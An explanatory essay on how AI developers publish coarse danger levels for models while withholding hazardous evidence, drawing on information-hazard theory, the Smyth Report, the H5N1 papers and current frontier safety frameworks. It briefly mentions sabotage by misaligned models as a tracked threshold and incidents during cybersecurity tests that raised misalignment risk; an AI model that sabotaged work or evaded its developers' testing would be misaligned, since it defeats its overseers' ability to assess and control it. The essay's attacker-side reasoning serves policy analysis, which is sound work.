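# Telling the public how dangerous AI models are without helping anyone misuse them

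## What is a public danger level for AI, and why not publish everything?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon, and then choose how much of the results to publish. A public danger level, which is a named tier such as "High" or "Critical", is one of the shortest things they can publish. They withhold most of the evidence for a model's tier because evidence that helps people prepare for an attack can also help others carry one out.

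Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this problem in early 2026. Its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to the program's developers. According to Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Publishing all the details would have given attackers flaws that nobody had fixed. But the software's maintainers needed some warning so they could prepare, and Anthropic expected other models to reach the same ability before long.

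So the company shared different things with different groups. It gave the model to eleven outside launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It reported flaws to the maintainers and discussed the model's abilities with US officials. It told the public about some flaws that maintainers had already patched, including one that was 27 years old. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a hash commitment, which is a short code computed from a secret document. The code can be used later to prove that the document existed and that nobody has changed it.

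Different people needed different things from that finding:

- Defenders, meaning those who maintain software or run networks, need the most detail and need it first. Nobody can patch a flaw from a danger level.
- Governments need enough to judge how severe the threat is and how soon other developers will have similar models.
- Customers need to know what the model might do on their systems, and whether new safeguards will block their legitimate work.
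- Investors need to know whether a danger finding will keep a product off the market. Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.
- The public needs to know whether to do anything now, such as installing updates, and whether the company and the government are handling the matter competently.

### From a test to a published judgment

Not every impressive AI skill is dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Musheno compares the pathway to a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a novice has few, so the same model can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other.

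*Uplift* is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model or from a piece of published information, so a careless report about a dangerous model can itself provide uplift.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Some are automated exams, and others compare people who have the model with people who don't. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing multistage laboratory work. Someone who heard only one of these results would misjudge the danger.

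A model's measured danger also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports biological uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. Comparing the same model with last year's models would presumably show less uplift.

Developers use *capability thresholds* to turn such results into decisions. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a developer says it will add *safeguards*, which are measures that make the ability harder to misuse. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The safeguards for this threshold include security controls and classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous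 content.

Whether a model has crossed such a line is often a judgment call. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" about whether Mythos Preview had crossed this threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway. By June 2026, it was treating Mythos 5 as having the ability. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the next threshold, for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

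Thresholds also miss some dangers. Anthropic noted that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from the requirements of its scaling policy, whose thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. Someone who watched only for threshold crossings would have missed the finding that led Anthropic to withhold the model.

The public learns of these judgments mainly through two kinds of document. A *system card* accompanies a particular model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A *risk report* is a developer's periodic assessment of the overall risks from its models, including ones it uses only internally. Before publishing its risk reports, Anthropic redacts some passages or figures to protect details such as its training methods and the organizations it works with.

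### Three kinds of status signal

The Mythos Preview system card is about 245 pages long, but most people will only ever see its conclusion, in a sentence or less. A *status signal* is any coarse public statement of danger that leaves out the evidence. The three kinds are danger levels, threshold crossings and attestations.

A *danger level* is the tier in which a developer or authority places a model or a situation. For instance, OpenAI rates models' hacking ability as High or Critical, and Anthropic describes overall risks in words such as "very low". Readers can't see how wide a tier is, and two models with the same label may differ greatly in what they can do. Readers also can't tell from a label why it changed. Anthropic changed its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low rather than very low" because of greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity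 tests.

A *threshold crossing* is a notice that a model has reached a level defined in advance. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. By itself, such a notice doesn't show how far past the threshold the model is or whether the new safeguards work. A weaker version, the *cannot-rule-out finding*, means that tests no longer show a model to be below the threshold. OpenAI had reported such a finding about Astra before its release. The cause may be a strong model or a weak test, and outsiders can't tell which.

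An *attestation* is a signed statement in which an outside party confirms that it has examined evidence and gives its conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends attestations for items whose details would be hazardous to publish. Readers can't see the evidence, so their trust in an attestation should depend on who chose the outside party, what it could examine, and whether it was free to report bad news.

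That last condition matters in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses reviews by outside evaluators who work inside a developer's offices. Its options for disclosure range from nothing, to a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a detailed report. The bare statement falls short of an attestation because it contains no conclusion, and the paper warns that it could create a false sense of security. The paper also describes an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing the review's purpose and dates. Where such clauses exist, a reader who sees only the bare statement can't tell whether the review was clean or the developer suppressed damning findings.

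### Information hazards

The usual argument for giving the public so little detail relies on the philosophical concept of an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, though that does harm too.

Bostrom then sorted these hazards by the kind of information passed on. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, which can be enough for a capable person to work out the details. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to attempt it, as with the nuclear bomb.

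An *attention hazard* is the narrower risk that a statement points attackers to a promising idea, even if it gives no instructions and the idea is already public. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for the ones most likely to succeed. If experts visibly concentrate on one weakness, they do part of that search for the adversary, so the fact that an idea is already on the internet doesn't fully justify publishing it.

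The three types fit disclosures about AI fairly well. A full transcript of a model helping with a weapon would be a data hazard. An announcement that a model has crossed a threshold can be an idea hazard, because it shows that the thing can be done. A danger level that names a particular field of attack may create an attention hazard.

Secrecy carries a similar risk, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He also declined to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness. So calling something an information hazard identifies a possible harm but doesn't settle whether to publish it.

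### The case for publishing

Paul Christiano made the best-known argument for openness in 2023, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He was then supporting ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. He considered whether such a team should publish its findings, since impressive results might attract more money to AI and speed up its development.

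Christiano answered that ignorance is the larger danger. Developers who underestimate a model will underinvest in precautions, such as protecting it from theft. Governments respond to evidence of dangerous abilities, and without it they may not act until there is a disaster. Even a careful company can fail if it wrongly believes, for example, that its model can't tell a test from real use. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

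Christiano granted that publication speeds up AI progress, but argued that this does less harm than it seems to. Enthusiasts for fast progress are already pushing hard enough to run into diminishing returns. People who work with language models already have a feel for what the models can do, so publication mostly informs people outside the field. Early investment also takes the easy gains, which leaves less room for acceleration later, when time is more valuable. For work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps), Christiano guessed that speeding progress up by one day now would slow it by half a day later. He put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from acceleration, and called the figure a wild guess.

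The argument is good for its purpose, but Christiano was thinking mostly about AI systems taking control from humans, and the downside he weighed was faster progress. He hardly considered malicious readers. This matters for the claim that publication mostly informs outsiders, because a would-be attacker may well be an outsider too. The 5–10 ratio therefore doesn't carry over to misuse. His point that withholding is not a safe default still applies, since people who don't know about a danger can't prepare for it.

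Another argument for publishing is accountability. Charnock and colleagues observe that if findings go only to the developer, it faces no public pressure to fix serious problems. A detailed report lets readers find gaps in the evidence and separate firm conclusions from tentative ones. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least quarterly, with a narrow right for developers to redact sensitive material. CSIS similarly wants developers to disclose enough about methods and limitations for auditing, without instructions that would enable misuse.

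### The case for telling fewer people

People who favor restricted sharing care about who gets the information first and about not being able to take back published details. They don't usually object to disclosure itself.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) sets out one such procedure. Whoever discovers that a model has an ability with both harmful and protective uses reports the evidence to a clearinghouse. The clearinghouse passes the noteworthy reports to defenders, who get as much time as possible to respond. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview followed roughly this order, although the company itself chose which defenders to include.

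Biologists have argued about what to publish for longer than AI researchers have. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, advise researchers to consider how much new information would help good and bad actors, and to disclose it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. Kevin Esvelt is stricter in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. He argues that a single well-meaning scientist can irreversibly release a dangerous detail, and that even citing a hazard that is already public makes it a little easier to find. For that reason, he left citations out of one paragraph.

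In AI, even sharing test results may be risky. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that it could spread dangerous abilities and could also lead a competitor that learns it is behind to sacrifice safety to catch up. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says detailed transcripts might reveal hazardous information even when the readers are professional evaluators. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on exchanges between government AI institutes, raises the possibility that even an estimate of misuse risk could give a malicious actor a reason to seek unauthorized access to the model. A statement about a model's danger could therefore do harm even if it contains no instructions for misuse.

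*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's aim to inform government authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The company decides what information to share. The reviewers found no commitment to share evaluation reports with the public.

Restricted sharing has two weak points. It protects people outside the circle only indirectly. A hospital that was not a Glasswing partner, for example, runs the same operating systems as the partners but has to wait for the patches. Also, if a government receives a private warning and does nothing, nobody outside can object. Restricted sharing seems most suitable when a short list of people can make a specific fix, as with a software flaw, and less so when the sensible response is a new law or a change in how millions of people behave.

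The two camps are also partly arguing about different things. Christiano mainly wanted people to know how capable models are, while Esvelt wanted to keep technical details out of reach. A status signal is an attempt to satisfy both by publishing the conclusion and holding back the details. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* already listed reporting only that a model has passed certain thresholds as an option.

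### Two tests for a signal

Whether the compromise works in a given case depends on two questions: does the signal change what a well-meaning reader does, and does it change what an attacker can do? Lewis and colleagues similarly advise weighing the help to both sides.

Anthropic's hash commitments don't help attackers, since nobody can recover a flaw from the hash, but they also give well-meaning readers nothing to act on until the details are published. A description of a patched flaw helps other developers, and it helps attackers only against machines that still lack the patch. Announcing that the danger level has risen from "very low" to "low" doesn't help attackers, though it is also hard to say who would act differently because of it.

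The hard cases are signals that affect both defenders and attackers. A statement that AI can now find unknown flaws in every major browser gives a security team a reason to patch faster and spend more. It also gives a criminal a reason to try the same thing with whatever model they have. Whether to publish the statement depends on which group can act on it sooner.

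## How can a coarse signal still help an attacker?

A status signal contains very little information. If a developer places a model in one of *k* danger levels, a reader learns at most log₂(*k*) *bits* from the level, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A five-level scale therefore carries at most about 2.3 bits. If the developer rates four areas on such a scale, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible announcements, so each update carries at most about 9.3 bits, which is less than a three-digit number carries.

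A level such as "Critical" gives a reader only a few bits of information, however much evidence the developer is holding back. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015), a paper on how computer systems leak secrets, proves more generally that an observer who can only sort the possible secrets into K groups learns at most log K bits.

Most updates carry less than the maximum information, because levels rarely change. If a level stays the same in nine updates out of ten, learning whether it changed provides about half a bit on average. That average understates how much a change reveals, because the update announcing it carries about 3.3 bits, while each of the other nine carries about 0.15.

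A more general problem with averages is that they suit an engineer who uses a channel many times, as *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains, but an adversary may see only one output. An alternative is to measure how much the output improves the adversary's chance of guessing the secret. By that measure, a signal with *k* possible values multiplies the chance of a correct first guess by at most *k*, averaged over the signals that might appear. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026), a paper on data privacy, uses the same kind of maximum as a ceiling on every average measure of leakage. A five-level signal might thus raise a one-in-a-million chance to five in a million, and the word "Critical" alone would not let anyone reconstruct an attack.

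Attackers don't usually need the whole secret. They may only need to decide whether to bother or where to start, and less than one bit of information can be enough for that.

### Two worked examples

Suppose an attacker is considering a route that costs 10 to try and pays 100 if it works. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%. The attacker estimates the chance at 5%, which would mean an average loss of 5, and so doesn't try.

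Then a developer issues a warning that is four times as likely to appear if the route works as if it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, the attacker should multiply the odds that the route works by four. Odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. The attacker now expects to gain about 7, so they try the route.

If the warning appears 80% of the time when the route works and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the attacker learns only about 0.06 bits from it on average. Even a warning just over twice as likely to appear when the route works as when it doesn't would have been enough to make the route worth trying. The limit on guessing doesn't protect against this either, because it is derived by assuming that wrong guesses have no downside, and that downside had held this attacker back.

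The effect of a warning depends heavily on what the attacker believed beforehand. Someone whose estimate starts at 15% would try anyway, so the warning changes nothing. But if that person knows the developer issues such warnings and none appears, the estimate falls to about 4% and the attack is no longer worthwhile. The same system can also draw in a more doubtful attacker when a warning does appear.

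In the other example, the attacker is willing but doesn't know where to look. Exactly one of 20 equally likely areas works, and finding it by trying them one at a time takes 10.5 tries on average. If a notice names the right group of four, the average falls to 2.5. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) calls this average *guessing entropy*, and it is often the most natural measure of what an attacker has saved. If each try takes a month, the notice saves eight months. Yet naming one group out of five carries 2.3 bits, the same as one reading on a five-level scale.

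An attacker who would have started with those four areas anyway saves no time. Finding the right area may also be the easy part if the work that follows takes years.

### Seven ways a warning leaks

The most basic leak is proof that an ability is possible. When a developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold, a rival who was unsure whether the ability was five months or five years away learns that it already exists. A second developer who later announces the same about a similar model gives away much less.

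*Naming the area* helps an attacker with the search. Bergen, in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*, quotes a 1999 letter about chemical and biological weapons by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command. Zawahiri wrote that the group "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to produce. The warnings had both named an area and suggested that the weapons would be easy to make. Lewis and colleagues give an older case, in which Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol and Japan inferred that the weapons must be useful. Al-Qaeda and Japan might have taken an interest in these weapons anyway, but neither needed instructions to do so.

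Protective advice can reveal the weak point. Advice to replace one component by Friday is more useful than advice to be careful, but it also gives an attacker a better idea of what to target.

Even the reason given for secrecy can reveal something useful to an attacker. In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. According to Lewis and colleagues, the journal's stated reason was that nobody had an antitoxin for it. Anyone who read that explanation learned of a gap in the defenses, though the gap may not have existed. When other laboratories later obtained samples, their results contradicted the original claim about antitoxins. In the meantime, withholding the sequence had severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment.

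Comparing successive notices can turn two vague statements into a fairly precise one. If a model's cybersecurity level rises between two releases, and the release notes list one major new tool, readers will suspect that the tool caused the rise. Together, twelve monthly updates could in principle carry up to 111 bits of information, though levels that change slowly carry far less.

The timing of a notice can also help an attacker. The figure of 9.3 bits covers only the levels, and if a notice can appear on any day of the year, its date carries up to 8.5 more bits. An unscheduled notice also implies that somebody thought the matter couldn't wait. A reader who knows which model was being tested that week, or which software company has just issued an urgent patch, can make a decent guess at the cause. Publishing on a fixed schedule removes most of this leak but delays some warnings.

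The last leak is the *wording of the threshold*. When a model crosses a threshold, the definition becomes a description of what that model can do. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, concerns significant help to people with basic technical training, so such people would learn from a notice of a crossing that a model could now help them significantly. The notice itself is only a yes, which carries one bit of information if yes and no were equally likely, but readers combine it with the definition they already have. An exact threshold makes it easier to hold a developer to its commitments, but it also leaks more when a model crosses it.

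### The Smyth Report

In August 1945, three days after dropping its second atomic bomb, the United States published the Smyth Report, a book-length account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth of how the bombs were made. The report was far longer than a danger level, but it followed the same principle of publishing the conclusions and general methods while withholding the details.

Some of the project's leaders wanted the report because they thought citizens needed the facts to make decisions about atomic weapons. Security officials wanted it because they thought that too many people knew too much for complete secrecy to last, and that an official account would limit what anyone else could say. In the foreword, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, threatened severe penalties under the Espionage Act for anyone who disclosed more than the report contained.

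Smyth wrote a fairly complete draft, then cut it to fit criteria that the project's leaders drew up. Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. President Truman decided to publish it on the advice of Groves, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the science administrator Vannevar Bush and others.

The Smyth Report included little from the work at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, beyond basic nuclear physics, according to *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* by the historian Wellerstein (2012). It left out implosion (one of the most sensitive parts of the design), the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. Groves cut the metallurgy and chemistry on the grounds that an average scientist would lack the materials to do the work, though Smyth wasn't sure how to apply that test. Groves also wanted more names in the report, because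 scientists who felt cheated of credit might give away secrets while claiming it. Officials thought even the intended title, *Atomic Bombs*, was so sensitive that they planned to stamp it on at the last moment, but they mostly forgot in the rush.

In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth argued that "the great disclosure" was Hiroshima itself. Scientists everywhere had known the basic principles before the American project began, but until August 6, 1945, they hadn't known whether anyone could turn those principles into a practical weapon. Smyth thought that this certainty, together with the basic principles, probably mattered more to other countries than either published information or spying.

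Smyth was defending his own report, and Soviet spies had been inside the project, so nobody can tell how much the report contributed. His better evidence is that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb very quickly even though the United States had officially released nothing about how to make one.

The report probably helped with the search. It described in general terms several processes for making bomb material. *Atomic Power and World Order*, a draft study from Yale (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), argues that a careful reader could tell which process had the fewest problems, and that another country could then concentrate on that one. The Americans had paid to pursue several at once. Groves had worried more about the details than about this kind of overview, which he thought people would learn from the newspapers anyway.

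The report also gave away information through a difference between two editions. The first printing mentioned an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. The Princeton University Press edition, published a month later, left that sentence out. The Russian translation mainly followed the Princeton edition, but it included the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet technical reader had gone through the text in great detail. Anyone with both editions could see which sentence the Americans had chosen to remove. But the sentence didn't explain the effect, and Smyth counted the physics behind it among the major secrets left out of the report.

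Other outsiders filled gaps in the report by themselves. A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, who had worked on radar and sonar but not on the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind it. The son of one of them recalls in the Princeton Alumni Weekly that they submitted a book in 1946. The manuscript discussed implosion, which the censors had removed completely from the report the year before. Security concerns delayed the book until 1948, and the physicists agreed to drop that discussion.

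In the report's favor, Americans had a long public argument about who should control atomic energy, which ended with Congress creating a civilian commission. Smyth doubted that this argument could have taken place with less information. He also believed the report had succeeded in limiting unofficial disclosures. By 1962 he didn't think it mattered much whether more secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two. Someone deciding in 1945 whether to publish might reasonably have cared more about such a delay.

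### The bird flu papers

The dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 more closely resembles the problem AI developers face, because it was explicitly about whether to publish a conclusion without its evidence.

In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team in the Netherlands had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the relatively few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread easily from person to person. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier called the result "very bad news" and that the press agreed. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to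 *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. In December, the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government also planned a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them, according to official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The board had no legal power to enforce its recommendation (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It relied on the authors and journals to cooperate, and they delayed publication during the debate.

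The plan lasted about three months. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, who read the full and redacted versions under tight security. Some observed that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, since the methods weren't new. The group also saw no practical way to share the details with the right laboratories worldwide while keeping them confidential. It agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the information.

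At the end of March, the NSABB reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. The papers came out in May and June.

Board members disagreed about why the board had changed its mind. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help officials watch for dangerous strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling", and that attention to laboratory mutations might distract from the ones that mattered in nature. Kenneth Berns gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency willing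 to run one. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the result they wanted.

The case suggests that anyone planning to withhold details should know in advance who will get them and how. It doesn't prove that redaction can't work, because the board came to see the papers as less dangerous and the system that redaction depended on never existed. The government's later policies moved much of the review earlier, before it funds an experiment.

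The coarse signal in this case was the conclusion that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and nobody tried to withhold it. Fouchier had announced it in Malta, and *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* dates the board's evaluation of the papers to October, a month later. Yet the conclusion was probably the most valuable single piece of information in either paper. The board noted that, until then, nobody had been sure such adaptation was possible. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes Fouchier as saying that "highly respected virologists" had thought it could never happen. Redaction would have dealt with the data hazard but not the idea hazard. The board accepted that because the bare conclusion was useful to defenders, who could start preparing for a natural version of the virus.

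The board and Osterholm both wanted less disclosure, but their statements together alerted the public to a result that might be more dangerous than the ones in the papers. In March, the board said that a certain kind of additional information should stay out of Fouchier's paper because it could be directly misused. Someone had also leaked a letter in which Osterholm mentioned a further unpublished result that Fouchier had described to the board. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), a report from a University of Minnesota news service, suggested that both referred to the same data. Osterholm declined to comment.

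### "Attackers already know"

People often reply that anyone capable of a serious attack already knows whatever a coarse warning could reveal. Fouchier similarly argued that terrorists had much easier options than modifying a flu virus, so none of them would bother with his virus.

Lewis and colleagues explain that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, and the information is easy to discover, they probably have it already or soon will, so sharing it widely mostly helps defenders. If the likely attackers are numerous and unsophisticated, many of them may never reach even an obvious insight on their own. The amount of work that remains once someone has the idea also matters. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, while one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

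The reply that "they already know" is weaker for coarse signals than it first appears, because knowing the science behind something is different from knowing that it will work. In 1945, a capable government already had the physics of an atomic bomb. Unless its spies were very good, it lacked assurance that the enormous expense would pay off, and that assurance could be conveyed without any technical detail. The reply is therefore a decent argument for publishing details that experts can easily rediscover, but a poor one for announcing that something works when experts still doubt it.

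Amateurs, by contrast, lack the skill to carry out an attack, though news that it is possible may give them a motive. Amateurs who heard that the bomb was possible still couldn't build one, so the news did no harm in their case. But an AI model that has crossed the threshold may supply much of the missing skill, so an amateur who hears the news could act on it fairly soon if the safeguards fail or a similar model is available without safeguards.

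By this reasoning, professional criminals learn almost nothing from a "High" rating for hacking in a year when several developers have announced the same thing. Attackers learn the most from the first announcement in a field where most experts thought the ability was years away, which is unfortunately also the announcement defenders most need to hear.

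## What danger levels do AI developers publish today?

Each AI developer that publishes danger levels writes its own scale, rates its own models on it, and can revise the scale later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with safety policies of this kind, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese companies. All twelve tie safeguards to capability thresholds, though the labels and their consequences differ considerably.

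### Five scales

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it might do damage from inside the company. OpenAI used to rate persuasion as well, but now handles it outside the framework.

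Anthropic has changed what its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) refer to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy defined levels of model ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic called those safeguards ASLs and committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Until October 2024, the term could also refer to the models themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped defining ASLs for future models because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. It now uses the term only for safeguards it already has. "ASL-3" therefore describes how Anthropic protects a model, and only indirectly indicates how dangerous the model is.

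Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a page updated on December 2. This version has four separate thresholds instead of a ladder, and none of them covers hacking. For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks a careful developer that paused by itself might leave AI development to less careful ones.

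The threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on the wording. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling is a stricter test than it sounds, because each year must bring two normal years' worth of progress. If a normal year multiplies effective scale (a combination of computing power and more efficient algorithms) by 9, a doubled year must multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

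Anthropic clarified in April that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to meet the threshold. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Two of Anthropic's statements about this threshold may therefore use different versions of it, which matters when comparing them.

Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, on April 17, 2026. Its main tool is the Critical Capability Level, the point at which a model could pose a severe risk without additional safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025), the previous version, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behavior on a large scale in high-stakes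 settings. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers these an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from 2025, bases its danger levels on a list of catastrophic outcomes. Cyber 1 is an automated break-in to a large corporate network that follows best security practice. Cyber 2 is finding and exploiting critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them. Two more outcomes concern chemical and biological weapons. Meta rates a model *critical* if it would uniquely enable one of these outcomes, and says it would stop developing such a model. It rates a model *high* if it would provide significant uplift toward an outcome without fully enabling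 it, and says it would not release such a model. It rates all other models *moderate*.

China has at least one public scheme, though it comes from a research institute and not a company. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that places models in green, yellow and red zones. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and crossing the red line means development or deployment should stop. The laboratory also tested other developers' models, including American ones, and placed every model it tested that summer in the green or yellow zone.

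| Scheme | Domains | Levels | What changes the level | What the developer announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Two thresholds: High, Critical | Test results and expert judgment; doubt can be enough | A level for each domain in the system card; for Astra, also notices before release |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological (two thresholds); sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Four separate thresholds | The company's judgment that a model has crossed one | Whether it believes it has crossed each threshold, in risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models |
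| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Critical Capability Levels, plus tracked levels in some domains | Early-warning tests, then a wider assessment | An aim to tell governments about unmitigated, material risks |
| Meta (2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Three: moderate, high, critical | Whether the model helps bring about a listed catastrophe | An overall rating and test scores, in the case of its Code World Model |
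| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (July 2025) | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical; persuasion; loss of control | Three zones: green, yellow, red | Crossing a yellow or red line | The zone of each tested model, in a technical report |

### Below, above and "cannot rule out"

Developers increasingly can't say whether a model is above or below a danger threshold, because the two conclusions require different kinds of evidence.

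A developer can show that a model is above a threshold by getting it to do the dangerous thing, or something very close to it. Showing that a model is below the threshold is harder, because the developer has to argue that nobody could get the model to do it. Failed attempts support that argument but don't prove it, because better prompting, additional training or longer runs might bring out more ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore describes test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

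Many tests also measure a substitute for the dangerous ability, since a developer can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon. OpenAI, for example, tests whether models can troubleshoot laboratory work, because it thinks a lack of hands-on laboratory knowledge is one of the main things that stop novices. Failing such a test is evidence for "below", because the model probably can't help a novice much, but passing shows only that the model may remove one of several obstacles. As models improve and start to pass these tests, the developer loses its evidence for "below" without yet having evidence for "above".

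If a threshold is at 70 on some scale of ability, a model that the evidence puts between 40 and 60 is below it, and one between 75 and 90 is above it. A range of 60 to 85 gives a cannot-rule-out finding. So does a range of 20 to 85, which might mean only that the tests were poor. In either case, further testing could show that the model is above or below the threshold.

A developer's response to such a finding depends on who has the burden of proof. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under these stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, because of such doubt. It hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons,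 but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT Agent as having reached the High level in biology. It had warned in June that its models were approaching that level. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution.

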